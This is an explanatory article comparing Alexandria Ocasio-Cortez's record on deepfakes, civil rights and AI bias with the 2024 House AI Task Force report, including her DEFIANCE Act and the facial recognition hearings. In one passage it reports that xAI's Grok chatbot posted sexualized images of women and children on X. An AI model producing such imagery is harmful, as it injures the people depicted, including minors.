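# Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence

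## The Task Force, her appointment and the report

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from New York. In 2024 she served on the House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence (the Task Force), a group of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats whom the House leadership asked to study artificial intelligence (AI) and advise Congress on it. The Task Force published its final report on 17 December 2024. Ocasio-Cortez has her own record on three of the subjects it covers: civil rights, labor and deepfakes, which are video, images or audio made or altered with AI that pass for faithful recordings. Comparing her record with the report takes some care because she appears to have said nothing in public about her work on the Task Force, and the report's chapters have no named authors.

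Ocasio-Cortez entered the House in 2019 and became known for the Green New Deal, a program of public investment to cut emissions and create jobs. Her committee work in 2024 was mostly on subjects other than AI. At the start of the 2023–24 Congress, her office told constituents that she was vice ranking member of the Committee on Oversight and Accountability, which made her its second most senior Democrat. She also joined the Committee on Natural Resources as ranking member, or lead Democrat, of its energy and minerals subcommittee. That subcommittee oversees mining and drilling on public lands, as E&E News noted in *How Green New Dealers became Washington power players*. Republicans held the majority, so neither post let her decide which bills advanced.

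### Creation and mandate

On 20 February 2024 the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each named twelve members to the task force. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, became chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, became co-chair. The Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) described the members as people with AI expertise who came from the relevant committees, but did not explain any individual choice, so any explanation of why Jeffries picked Ocasio-Cortez is a guess. Of her two committees, Oversight is the more likely reason, because it handles how federal agencies buy and run technology.

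The leaders asked for a comprehensive report with guiding principles, recommendations and "bipartisan policy proposals", written in consultation with the committees of jurisdiction, the standing committees that handle bills on each subject. The Task Force could not pass a bill, amend one or send one to the House floor. Those powers stayed with the committees. In early 2025 Obernolte argued for a select committee on AI, a more formal body. He said in Axios' *What we're hearing* (2025) that he met resistance from committees that suspected him of wanting to take over their territory. Ami Bera, a California Democrat on the Task Force, had hoped for something similar. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) described delivery of the report as the end of the Task Force's work, and neither man had got what he wanted by then.

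In between, the members held hearings and roundtables and heard from more than a hundred experts. Some also gathered evidence on their own. Bera, for instance, sent a request for information to healthcare organizations, according to Kudrin and colleagues. Two appendices to the report cover the membership and the events. They show that Ocasio-Cortez belonged to the group and what the group did together, but not what she argued for in its meetings.

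NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations* reports that the members adopted the recommendations unanimously. This is the firmest evidence of Ocasio-Cortez's part in the outcome. She let the recommendations go out as the common position of a group that ranged from her to some very conservative Republicans. The vote doesn't show whether she was enthusiastic, thought the text was harmless, or preferred getting half of what she wanted to having no report.

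### What she said, and what her colleagues said

Ocasio-Cortez seems not to have marked her appointment in public. Johnson's announcement includes statements from the two leaders and the two co-chairs, but names her only in the list of members. Two weeks later, on 7 March, she introduced the DEFIANCE Act, a bill to let people shown in sexual deepfakes sue those responsible. The release, *Rep. Ocasio-Cortez Leads Bipartisan, Bicameral Introduction of DEFIANCE Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2024), does not mention the Task Force, although Lieu was among the bill's co-sponsors. Her office's press archive from mid-May to early July has nothing on it either. In the second half of the year, the entries plainly about AI are a statement in July and a roundtable in September, both on sexual deepfakes.

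She was just as quiet when the report came out. Her office's archive has nothing between a climate letter on 5 December and a statement on 7 January 2025 about her new seat on the Energy and Commerce Committee. *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, the joint release from the Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, again quotes only the leaders and co-chairs. She is not known to have discussed the Task Force in any interview or social media post from 2024.

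The archive of the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez lists eight items between 14 May and 10 July 2024 alone, so her silence on the report was not a general habit. Little should be read into it, though, because it could mean indifference, a crowded calendar or a preference for talking about her own bill. That December she was running to become the top Democrat on the Oversight Committee, as CBS News' *Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez launches bid to lead Democrats on House Oversight Committee* reported. She lost to Gerry Connolly of Virginia, which Common Dreams' *AOC Won't Seek Oversight Role* (2025) mentioned the following spring. Nothing on record connects that contest with her silence on the report.

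Several of her Democratic colleagues did say what they wanted. Sara Jacobs of California called for guardrails against bias and discrimination and for the Global South to have a say in how the world governs AI, in a statement issued on the day of the appointments, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Rep. Sara Jacobs Named to Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A day later, the Democrats on the Science Committee publicized the appointment of three of their members in Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Three Democratic Science Committee Members Tapped for Bipartisan AI Taskforce* (2024).

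Yvette Clarke of New York gave FedScoop an interview the same week, published as *With House AI task force, Rep. Yvette Clarke is ready*. She named data privacy and algorithmic bias as the foundations and said she distrusted voluntary commitments by AI companies, because companies have a profit motive and may have blind spots. Clarke had already introduced bills on biased systems, deepfakes and facial recognition in public housing, so anyone could check her priorities against them.

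A week after the appointments, FedScoop's *As House task force work begins, Rep. Bonamici is 'very worried'* reported that Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon was worried about bias, lack of consent, discrimination and privacy. She was preparing a House version of the No Robot Bosses Act, a Senate bill on AI in the workplace. She also opposed leaving AI law to the states, an issue that divides both parties: "I don't think we can have 50 different systems".

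A reader can compare these three members' February priorities with the December report. Clarke also gave her own assessment on publication day, when the Office of Rep. Yvette Clarke (2024) called the report a step forward but an incomplete account of her goals. Ocasio-Cortez left no list of priorities at the start and no assessment of the report at the end. Her views have to be drawn from bills, hearings and speeches on other occasions, some of them later than the report. A position she took in 2023 could in principle have influenced the text, but one she took in 2026 could not, and it is also poor evidence of what she thought while the Task Force was working.

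### The report

The report has 273 pages and fifteen chapters. Four chapters cover sectors of the economy: farming, healthcare, finance and small firms. The other eleven cover the government's own use of AI, federal preemption (the overriding of state laws by federal law), privacy, national security, research and technical standards, civil rights, schooling and the workforce, intellectual property, content authenticity (how to tell real media from fake), the choice between open and closed models, and the energy that data centers consume. Her three subjects do not correspond exactly to three chapters. Deepfakes, for example, come up under both content authenticity and intellectual property, and readers interested in her concerns about work and data centers need both the workforce and energy chapters.

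Each chapter gives background and then formal conclusions, which are either key findings (what the members hold to be true) or recommendations (what they advise Congress or the agencies to do). The report has 66 key findings and 89 recommendations, though the co-chairs' introductory letter gives 85 recommendations, and Kudrin and colleagues repeat that figure. The background passages often describe a danger, a state law or a pending proposal at length without the members taking a position on it, so a description of something Ocasio-Cortez has called for does not amount to the Task Force agreeing with her.

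The report has seven principles, two of which most shape its recommendations. The first is sectoral regulation, or leaving AI to the agencies that already oversee each field. A banking regulator would deal with AI in lending and a housing agency with AI in tenant selection, with no single AI law and no new AI regulator. Obernolte argued for this approach at the press conference covered in Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024), saying that regulators are already doing the job and Congress should give them the tools and resources. He added that many departments already have the resources they need, which leaves some doubt about how much new money he had in mind.

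This principle works where an agency already has authority over whoever is using the AI, as a bank's supervisor does when the bank turns down loan applicants with a biased model. No agency supervises a teenager who makes a fake nude picture of a classmate, so the sectoral approach has little to offer there until a legislature writes a law on the conduct itself. For that reason alone, the report has to treat deepfakes differently from lending, whatever any member wanted.

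The other principle is that Congress should legislate in steps as it learns more, rather than attempt one comprehensive statute. "We think we've got some runway", Obernolte told reporters. In the chapter on preemption, for example, the members set out several ways for Congress to override state AI laws, including a temporary bar on state action and national minimum or maximum standards. According to the summary by Kudrin and colleagues, they then recommended a study. They did not find that restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and run, were justified at present, but they did not rule out restrictions later. They gave no legislative advice on copyright because so many lawsuits were pending.

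The Task Force took an incremental approach partly out of conviction and partly to keep its 24 members together. In February, House leaders had asked for principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals. The December release from the Office of Rep. Hakeem Jeffries lists only principles and recommendations. Axios reported that the members decided against naming specific bills because they kept disagreeing over language and the attempt was proving counterproductive. The report did not name Clarke's bill on bias assessments. Obernolte and Lieu, who ran the Task Force, had sponsored the AI Grand Challenges Act, a plan for prize competitions in research, but the report did not name that either. The lack of an endorsement for a bill by Ocasio-Cortez is therefore no sign that her colleagues disliked it.

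The report's recommendations are not binding. Obernolte told NOTUS that the report would work only if future Congresses carried out some of them. Republicans already held the House and were about to take the White House and the Senate, so they had little reason to hurry AI bills through in the last days of 2024.

### How to compare a member with a consensus text

"Agreement" can mean several things here, and using the loosest meaning makes it easy to find a lot of agreement. Three questions distinguish these meanings, and each applies to deepfakes, civil rights and labor in turn.

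Ocasio-Cortez and the Task Force can agree most easily on which harms need addressing. Axios reported that members generally agreed that harms such as bias needed mitigating but disagreed about how to do it. Nearly all the members share that view of the harms, so holding it would do little to distinguish her from them.

Ocasio-Cortez and the members may condemn the same thing but propose different remedies. One possible remedy is a civil right of action, which would let victims sue the wrongdoer under statute without waiting for a prosecutor. Others are technical labels on AI-made images and a public education campaign. Their positions also differ if she names a specific instrument and the members recommend only that Congress consider the problem.

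A remedy counts as binding here if, once Congress or an agency did exactly what the report recommends, some person, company or agency would have a duty that a court or regulator could enforce. The test is hypothetical because no recommendation in the report binds by itself. A recommendation to enact a statute with a right to sue would pass. The result often depends on the recommendation's verb. Advice that Congress "explore" transparency for people affected by automated decisions fails, because Congress could explore the matter for a year, do nothing further and still have followed the advice.

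Even a full match on all three would not show whether she had influenced the report. If it contained a recommendation on discrimination that she could have written, the source could also be Jacobs, Bonamici or Clarke, who had all declared the same concern before the work began. It could equally be one of the more than a hundred experts who spoke to the members, the standing committees that were consulted, or the staff, whom Lieu publicly thanked for their part in creating the report. A member may also have great influence by getting a sentence removed, which the published version would not show. Showing influence would require drafts with comments, minutes of the meetings, or a colleague willing to say who asked for what. Without such evidence, the comparison can establish only where her positions coincide with the common text, and how strongly.

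## Deepfakes: her bill and the report's recommendations

Ocasio-Cortez's deepfake bill, the DEFIANCE Act (Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act), was before the House for nearly all of the Task Force's existence, but it did not come out of the Task Force. According to Tech Policy Press' *DEFIANCE Act of 2024*, senators introduced their version on 30 January 2024, three weeks before House leaders appointed the Task Force's members. Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, led the Senate bill. Ocasio-Cortez's House version is dated 6 March, a day before her office announced it.

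### The text of the bill

Since 2022, federal law has let people sue anyone who discloses real intimate images of them without their consent. The House bill, U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2024* (2024), would extend that law to any "digital forgery", meaning an intimate picture or video of an identifiable person, made or altered with AI or other technology, that a reasonable person could not tell from a genuine one. This definition excludes much of what people call deepfakes, including faked campaign speeches, which are not intimate, and cloned voices, which are not visual. It also excludes crude cartoons, because nobody would mistake them for photographs.

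Someone who posts a realistic fake nude is equally liable whether they label it as AI-generated or pass it off as real. That rule makes sense only if the injury comes from the exposure rather than the deception.

The person in the image may sue in federal court, and a guardian may sue for a child. They may sue anyone who knowingly disclosed or solicited a forgery, or who knowingly made or possessed one intending to disclose it. A separate clause covers anyone who knowingly made a forgery, even with no plan to show it to others. In every case, the defendant must have known that the person had not consented or recklessly disregarded that fact. Reckless disregard roughly means seeing a serious risk that there was no consent and going ahead anyway.

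The bill has no separate rule for AI companies or social media platforms. A plaintiff suing a company would have to prove the same knowledge as one suing an individual, and would often struggle to show that the company knew about a particular image. The Fox News headline *Bipartisan push to sue AI companies over deepfake images* (2026) therefore makes the bill sound broader than it is.

A plaintiff who won could recover either actual losses or a fixed $150,000, plus legal costs. With the fixed sum, victims would not have to put a dollar value on a damaged reputation. The judge could order the defendant to stop showing the image, and could also let the plaintiff use a pseudonym and keep the image in the court's custody. Without such protections, a lawsuit could draw more attention to the image the victim wants to suppress. Victims would have ten years to sue from the day they discovered the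 violation or turned 18, whichever came later. States could still pass laws at least as protective, so the bill largely avoids the dispute over federal preemption.

A right to sue helps victims most when they can identify the defendant and the defendant has money. It would help less against an anonymous account or a fifteen-year-old classmate.

### Her reasons

When she introduced the bill, Ocasio-Cortez said in a release from her office that 96% of deepfake videos online were nonconsensual pornography and that victims had waited too long for a federal law. The release does not mention that she had been a target herself.

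She discussed that a month later in an interview with Rolling Stone, which OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Porn Causes Harm and Prompts Legislative Action* (2024) lists under 8 April 2024. She had been scrolling through X during a meeting when she came across a fake image of herself performing a sexual act. She said that for her, as a survivor of sexual assault, the image "resurfaces trauma". Mediaite's *AOC Sounds Alarm Over Deepfakes After She’s Targeted with AI Porn* quotes her calling deepfakes a way of "digitizing violent humiliation". She also argued in the interview that the harm goes beyond individual victims, because the technology makes it possible to degrade a whole class of people at scale.

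In September 2024, while the Task Force was still at work, she and Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, hosted a roundtable on the subject for the Democratic Women's Caucus. According to Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's *Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, DWC Policy Co-Chair Ayanna Pressley* (2024), their guests were the actor Sophia Bush and Omny Miranda Martone, founder of the Sexual Violence Prevention Association. Martone's group had helped write the bill.

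She made her fullest statement in January 2026, at a press conference with the media personality Paris Hilton. She compared making such images to rape, saying that both are about "power, domination, and humiliation", and said that women lose jobs and teenagers change schools because of them. In the transcript in *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), she also told students that they "most likely" know a victim, which overstates the figure she had just cited, that one in eight teenagers knows a friend who has been targeted in this way.

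### What the Task Force recommended

In the report's chapter on intellectual property, the members advise Congress to counter the harm from deepfakes. They suggest nationwide identity-based rights, consistent with the First Amendment, that would give people legal control over the use of their own face, voice or likeness. These rights would help singers whose voices are cloned as well as victims of fake nudes.

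The chapter on content authenticity is closer to her concerns. In it, the members called nonconsensual intimate imagery one of the most pervasive harms from synthetic content. They cited a 2023 study in which 98% of deepfake videos were pornographic, close to the 96% she had used in March. Both figures show what people mostly use the technology for, not how many people it has hurt. The members also noted that no federal law restricted using AI to make nonconsensual intimate images.

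Two of the chapter's recommendations bear directly on her bill. One, "Address demonstrable harms, not speculative harms", favors narrow laws about injuries people already suffer over broad laws about what synthetic media might do someday. Sexual deepfakes are a very clear case of demonstrable harm. In its statement, the American Civil Liberties Union called the Task Force "appropriately cautious" on deepfakes and praised it for recognizing that legislators should consider many kinds of tailored tools.

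The other recommendation, "Ensure victims have the necessary tools", leaves Congress to choose the tools. A right to sue and a procedure for getting a website to delete an image both qualify, and a criminal statute or a helpline could too.

The members did not ask Congress to pass the DEFIANCE Act, although the Senate had passed its version without objection on 23 July 2024, five months before the report came out. They endorsed no bills by name, and Rep. Yvette Clarke's office said in a statement that the report "wasn't geared to detail specific legislative recommendations".

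### How closely the two match

Ocasio-Cortez and the Task Force agree almost completely about the harm deepfakes do. Both single out sexual images among the uses of deepfakes, and they justify this with nearly the same statistic. This agreement is more specific than a shared dislike of bias or fraud, because the members could have put elections or financial scams first. It is still weak evidence about her in particular, since senators of both parties had reached the same view before the Task Force existed.

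The report's recommendations match her bill less closely on the remedy. Her bill would satisfy the recommendation on tools for victims, but so would laws that she might consider inadequate. The closest match to her remedy is the identity right in the chapter on intellectual property, because people normally enforce a right over their own likeness by suing whoever violates it. But the members only suggested that right, and it would cover much more than her bill does.

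Neither recommendation would bind anyone under the test set out earlier. "Ensure" is a firmer verb than "explore", and Congress would have to do something to follow the advice. But it could do so by funding a helpline, which would give wrongdoers and websites no new duty that a court could enforce. Under her bill, people who make or spread these images would owe damages to the person in them.

Much of the chapter on content authenticity is about methods such as watermarks and records of where a file came from. These methods help when people might believe a fake, but they do little for a student whose classmates share a picture they know is false, a situation the bill's rule on labels covers.

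### The free-speech objection

Laws against deepfakes restrict expression because of its content, and American courts are suspicious of such laws. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, explained the difficulty in a letter to Durbin and Graham in June 2024. Some nonconsensual imagery is legally obscene and has no constitutional protection, but much of it is not. A court would therefore presume that a law against imagery that isn't obscene is invalid, and uphold it only if it was the least restrictive way to serve a compelling government interest, a test few laws pass.

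CDT (2024) nevertheless endorsed the bill and expected it to be one of the rare exceptions. It argued that the interest is compelling because the images can cause severe and lasting harm and drive the people in them out of public debate. The bill is also narrow. It covers only intimate depictions, has exceptions for disclosures such as those made in good faith to help the victim, and does not punish innocent mistakes about consent. On this last point CDT cited *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment requires proof of recklessness, and nothing stricter, in threat cases. Fight for the Future (2024), another digital-rights group and a frequent opponent of internet regulation, also endorsed the bill, partly because it considered the bill compatible with the First Amendment.

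These endorsements matter because both groups would normally be among the first to object. They don't settle the question, which no court can decide until the bill becomes law. The clause on making a forgery looks the most open to challenge. CDT's letter describes liability for people who make one "with intent to disclose it", and most of the harms the letter lists come from circulation. The House text also covers a person who makes an image and keeps it private, and the government's interest in that case is harder to show. The rule on labels could also be a problem. A realistic nude of a politician, clearly marked as satire, would still meet the definition, and its maker would have a serious First Amendment argument.

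The objection is stronger against broad identity rights. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, urged senators to reject the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would create a property right in a person's look and voice. The EFF argued that such a right would cover parody, news and criticism. Congress could write a narrower identity right, and the Task Force said that any such right must respect the First Amendment. But the Task Force did not say how to limit the right, whereas her bill is limited to intimate images that look real.

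### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Within six months of the report, Congress passed a law to help victims, though not the bill Ocasio-Cortez had proposed. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including deepfakes. It also requires websites to remove them within 48 hours and to make reasonable efforts to remove copies, according to The Hill's *Ocasio-Cortez reintroduces bill to empower AI deepfake victims* (2025).

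The new law leaves criminal cases to prosecutors, who must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A civil right of action lets the victim sue. She has to show only that her account is more likely true than not, and any damages go to her. Aikey (2026), in the University of Cincinnati Law Review, argues that removal alone is not enough and that inconsistent state laws leave many survivors without a meaningful remedy.

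The second difference is that the TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish these images, while the DEFIANCE Act would also let victims sue over the making of them. The Task Force's members had written that no federal law restricted making such images with AI, so the DEFIANCE Act addresses that gap more fully than the law Congress passed.

Ocasio-Cortez has treated the TAKE IT DOWN Act and her own bill as complementary. In January 2026 she called the act a "tremendous step" and said that it "gave us removal", while her bill would bring "recourse and restitution". The report's recommendation on tools for victims fits both, so Congress could claim to have followed it without creating a right to sue.

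### The DEFIANCE Act since the report

In December 2024, the month the report came out, the AI advocacy group Encode (2024) published an open letter urging Congress to pass the bill before the session ended. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, signed it alongside CDT and the National Education Association. The House did not vote on the bill, which expired at the end of that Congress.

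Ocasio-Cortez reintroduced the bill on 21 May 2025, two days after Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Her new Republican co-lead was Laurel Lee of Florida, who had also served on the Task Force. At least three former members have now publicly backed a federal right to sue, including Lieu, a Task Force co-chair who co-sponsored the bill in 2024. Lee became co-lead after the report was published, so her role does not show what she argued for while members were writing it.

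Martone told Axios (2025) that the Senate would probably act on the bill "very quickly" and the House a few months later. The Senate took nearly eight months, passing it on 13 January 2026 by unanimous consent, which lets a bill pass without a recorded vote if no senator objects. By then there was a public outcry over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which had posted sexualized images of women and children on X, according to ArcaMax. Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok.

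The Senate's text is somewhat tougher than the House bill of 2024. The fixed sum rises to $250,000 if the conduct is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and a plaintiff who claims actual damages could include the defendant's profits. Courts could also add punitive damages and order the defendant to delete the images. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, one change makes the text more lenient, because someone who asks for a forgery is liable only if he also receives it.

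Johnson told The Independent early in 2026 that he was "certainly in favor of it", but that the House still had to "find the vote tally". On 22 January, Ocasio-Cortez, Lee and Hilton urged him to schedule a vote, joined by Republicans Nancy Mace and Anna Paulina Luna. "For too long, our laws have lagged behind this technology", Lee said, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paris Hilton teams up with AOC to push House*.

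No vote followed. In July 2026, days after Graham's death, Ocasio-Cortez praised his part in getting the bill through the Senate and said the question for the House was one for Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee. Her version had been in his committee since the day she introduced it. Later that month, Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relayed a report that House Republican leaders were holding the bill back to deny her a victory before a possible run for president in 2028. DeFrank's *AOC Says Bipartisan Bill Against Sexual Predators Is Frozen in Congress* (2026) reported that she, too, thought the bill was stuck because her name was on it.

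That may be right, but the public evidence is thin. Raw Story's account is second-hand and relies on unnamed sources, and Ocasio-Cortez has an obvious interest in the explanation. The House also failed to take up the bill in 2024, when a 2028 presidential run was a more distant prospect. Jordan's committee cannot be the only obstacle, because the House has kept the Senate's bill "at the desk", so no committee has it and the leadership could bring it straight to the floor.

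Hilton returned to the Capitol on 17 November 2026 to ask again for a vote. She said more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). By early December the House had not voted. If it does not pass the bill before this Congress ends, the sponsors will have to introduce it a third time and get it through the Senate again.

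## Civil rights: biased systems, facial recognition and who enforces the law

Ocasio-Cortez has mostly asked questions about biased AI, whereas her bill on deepfakes contains definitions and dollar amounts. The main questions date from 2019 and 2020, years before the Task Force existed. She does not appear to have said anything in public about algorithmic bias in 2024.

### Her questions in 2019 and 2020

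Ocasio-Cortez first took up algorithmic bias less than three weeks after entering Congress, at a Martin Luther King Jr. event in Harlem where she also spoke with the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates (ABC News, *Ta-Nehisi Coates and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez discuss Martin Luther King Jr*, 2019). She said that algorithms carry people's assumptions because people make them. Live Science quoted her as concluding that "if you don't fix the bias, then you're just automating the bias".

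That May she questioned witnesses at an Oversight Committee hearing on facial recognition, software that compares a photograph of a face with a database of known faces (House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *Facial Recognition Technology*, 2019). One witness, the MIT researcher Joy Buolamwini, had tested programs from IBM, Microsoft and Amazon that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They were wrong about no more than 1% of lighter-skinned men but, in the worst case, more than 30% of darker-skinned women.

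Buolamwini traced the gap to the choice of photographs. Such a program learns from examples which features matter, and if few of the examples show dark-skinned women, it learns little about telling their faces apart. The test photographs can then hide the problem. If 95% of the faces in a test belong to a group on which the program errs 1% of the time, and the other 5% to a group on which it errs 30% of the time, its overall accuracy is still above 97%. As a real example, Buolamwini cited the 97% accuracy that Facebook reported in 2014 on a standard test set that was about 77% male and 80% white. One set from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests these programs, was 75% male and 80% lighter-skinned.

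Ocasio-Cortez asked which groups the facial recognition programs worked best on and who designed them. Buolamwini answered "white men" to both. Ocasio-Cortez concluded that one demographic had built a technology that worked mostly for itself and was trying to impose it on the whole country. Her conclusion conflates two explanations for the errors: who designed the programs and what data they used. Buolamwini's evidence was about the data, and a more diverse team of engineers using the same photographs would build programs with much the same errors.

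The conclusion was also too sweeping by the time of the committee's third hearing, in January 2020. By then NIST had tested many programs on matching faces, which is closer to what police do than guessing gender. Its witness, Charles Romine, said most of them made more mistakes on racial minorities, women, children and older people. But a few were accurate enough that the differences were minimal, according to the House transcript. Another witness, Brenda Leong, said government contracts overwhelmingly went to the most accurate programs.

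At that hearing, Ocasio-Cortez asked what a person can do after a false match. In her example, a store's cameras wrongly identify a shopper as a criminal, and an officer stops the shopper outside. The shopper may never learn that facial recognition was involved. Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher, told her that such a person had very few options. Illinois lets people sue companies that misuse their biometric data, but they have to know that a company collected and misused the data, and be able to afford a lawsuit. Ocasio-Cortez said the technology was "almost automating injustices".

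Police secrecy about facial recognition matters as much as the technology's error rate. At the 2019 hearing, Clare Garvie, a Georgetown researcher, said New York police had made nearly 3,000 arrests involving facial recognition, and that the vast majority of defendants never heard about it. Defendants can't challenge evidence they don't know exists, and Neema Singh Guliani of the American Civil Liberties Union said the lack of notice was a big reason why no federal appeals court had ruled on the practice.

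Ocasio-Cortez also argued in 2019 that companies and agencies were obtaining images of people's faces without consent, an objection that better software would not have answered. She compared the right to control one's face with the right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade*, but the comparison lost its precedent when the Supreme Court overruled *Roe* in 2022. The argument was also weak against Facebook, one of her targets, because constitutional privacy rights restrain governments rather than companies. Garvie corrected her on the source of the images, noting that most police systems search driver's license photographs or mug shots, which agencies collect themselves.

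After the 2019 hearing, she told reporters that she was "absolutely concerned" about facial recognition as a means of social control, according to BuzzFeed News' *AOC*. IAPP's *Bipartisan lawmakers look to ban facial recognition in absence of rules* described her as intent on legislation. Jim Jordan, the Republican whose committee has since held her deepfake bill, was also intent on it at the time. In 2020 he proposed finding out which federal agencies used the technology and stopping them from expanding it in the meantime. Several witnesses had wanted a moratorium on police use. Ocasio-Cortez said "We got to get something done" but did not name a bill at either hearing.

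### What the Task Force wrote

The civil rights chapter of the Bipartisan House AI Task Force report (2024, pp. 78–86) gives examples of automated systems harming innocent people. Police arrested innocent people after false facial recognition matches, and a state's automated system falsely charged people with unemployment fraud. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and its system flagged innocent customers.

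Rite Aid closely resembled the store in Ocasio-Cortez's hypothetical. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), it was still using its facial recognition system when she asked her question. In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement that barred the company from using facial recognition for security for five years. The FTC acted under its general power against unfair business practices, without any law on AI. The case is good evidence that an existing agency can deal with a biased system, though doing so took years.

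According to the ACLU's summary, the members said bias can come from a system's design, its training data or mistakes by the people using it. They also recognized that an accurate system can make existing bias worse, as the NAACP Legal Defense Fund noted in its statement, LDF (2024). One way this happens is through proxies. A lender may remove race from its data but leave in zip codes. Because many American neighborhoods are segregated, a zip code is a good predictor of an applicant's race, and a model trained on past loans can reproduce past racial patterns in lending without data on anyone's race. Collecting more photographs or loan files does not fix this. This account of bias is broader than the one Ocasio-Cortez gave in 2019, although her remark about automating human assumptions covers it.

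The chapter's two key findings are that improper use of AI can violate laws and deprive Americans of their rights, and that understanding the flaws of AI models can help people avoid harmful uses. Neither is controversial, but much of the chapter depends on an assumption in the first, that existing law already forbids a good deal of improper AI use.

The first of five recommendations is to keep humans involved when AI contributes to highly consequential decisions, so that someone can catch and correct errors. Whoever uses the system, such as a benefits office or a bank, would have to do this, but the members did not say who should require it or what a reviewer must check. That leaves a large gap, because police officers had already reviewed the matches that led to wrongful arrests. Reviewers can also add mistakes. In 2019, Garvie told the committee about a sheriff's office that charged a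 man to whom the software had given a 70% confidence score, even though it had given another man 90%.

The members also advised agencies to understand and prevent discrimination in decisions made with AI, which would require federal officials to examine the systems they use or oversee. Third, they recommended that Congress give each sector's regulators the tools and expertise to handle AI, which in practice means money, technical staff and perhaps new legal powers.

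The fourth recommendation is to explore transparency for people affected by AI decisions. It comes closest to what Ocasio-Cortez asked about in 2020, since people can't contest what a computer did if they don't know it was involved. But Congress would only have to explore the idea. The last recommendation is to support technical standards and evaluations. NIST would do much of that work, but it cannot compel anyone to use the results. Romine told the committee that NIST supplies the science and leaves policy to others. Better tests would still help with the problem Buolamwini found, provided the test sets included enough of the people on whom the programs fail.

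The members also asked for further study and warned that recent Supreme Court decisions might weaken the agencies they were relying on. *Loper Bright* (2024), for example, ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency that applies a lending law from the 1970s to a machine-learning model now has to persuade a judge that its reading is the best.

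### How far they agree

Ocasio-Cortez and the other task force members had very similar concerns about false matches, wrongful arrests and bias spread by automation. The Republican chair signed a report that treats discrimination by AI as a real, current problem, which was harder to predict than agreement about sexual deepfakes.

The remedies are harder to compare because she never settled on one. She asked about consent and recourse against companies and agencies. The members' five recommendations might lead to more transparency, which could make recourse easier, but they did not include a new right to sue, a consent rule for face data, or the moratorium that witnesses had urged her committee to support.

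None of the recommendations would by itself create a new duty that a court could enforce. The advice to agencies about discrimination is the firmest, but an agency could satisfy it with training and internal reviews. The recommendation on regulators could still help, because a bank already has a legal duty not to discriminate, and a regulator with more engineers could enforce that duty more often.

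Outside accounts of who got civil rights into the report point to other people. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *House Bipartisan AI Task Force Report Recognizes Need for AI Safeguards* (2024) credited Jeffries and Lieu. In the Washington Examiner's *Foushee's priorities of civil rights, civil liberties in House report*, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina said she had championed civil rights on the Task Force. Damon Hewitt, president of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, had spoken on a Task Force panel on the subject, according to his group's *Lawyers Committee Recognizes House Taskforce AI Report Recommendations*. This doesn't rule out a contribution from Ocasio-Cortez, but nobody has publicly described one.

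### Existing agencies or new rules

The case for relying on existing agencies is that civil rights laws apply regardless of the technology used. A landlord who turns away Black tenants breaks the law even if he uses a model to do it. Leong made this point in 2020, telling Rep. Rashida Tlaib that laws on unequal impact "don't go out the window" because a technology is new. Federal agencies took the same view in April 2023, when they jointly pledged to enforce civil rights law against automated systems. The Justice Department later announced that five more agencies had joined the pledge.

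Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, praised the Task Force for this approach. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) quotes him as saying that sectoral regulators make oversight "practical and precise". A new AI regulator would have to learn what a banking supervisor already knows about sound loans. Castro also liked the absence of "sweeping mandates or untested ideas".

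Critics objected mainly to when regulators would act. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called the approach "ex-post", meaning that regulators step in after the harm. Willmary Escoto of the digital-rights group Access Now was encouraged by the report but wanted developers or users to assess a system's effects before deploying it. The 2019 and 2020 hearings support their objection, because an agency that waits for complaints will receive few about systems that their victims don't know exist.

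The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law proposed the most specific alternative, a model bill that would prohibit algorithmic discrimination, create a duty of care for AI use, require testing for bias before and after deployment, and give people a right to an explanation. *Senate AI Report Does Not Sufficiently Protect Civil Rights*, the group's response to an earlier Senate report, lists those terms. Hewitt welcomed the House report but said that legislation "must immediately follow". The ACLU also praised the members for recognizing that AI is "harming people right now", and asked for more concrete action.

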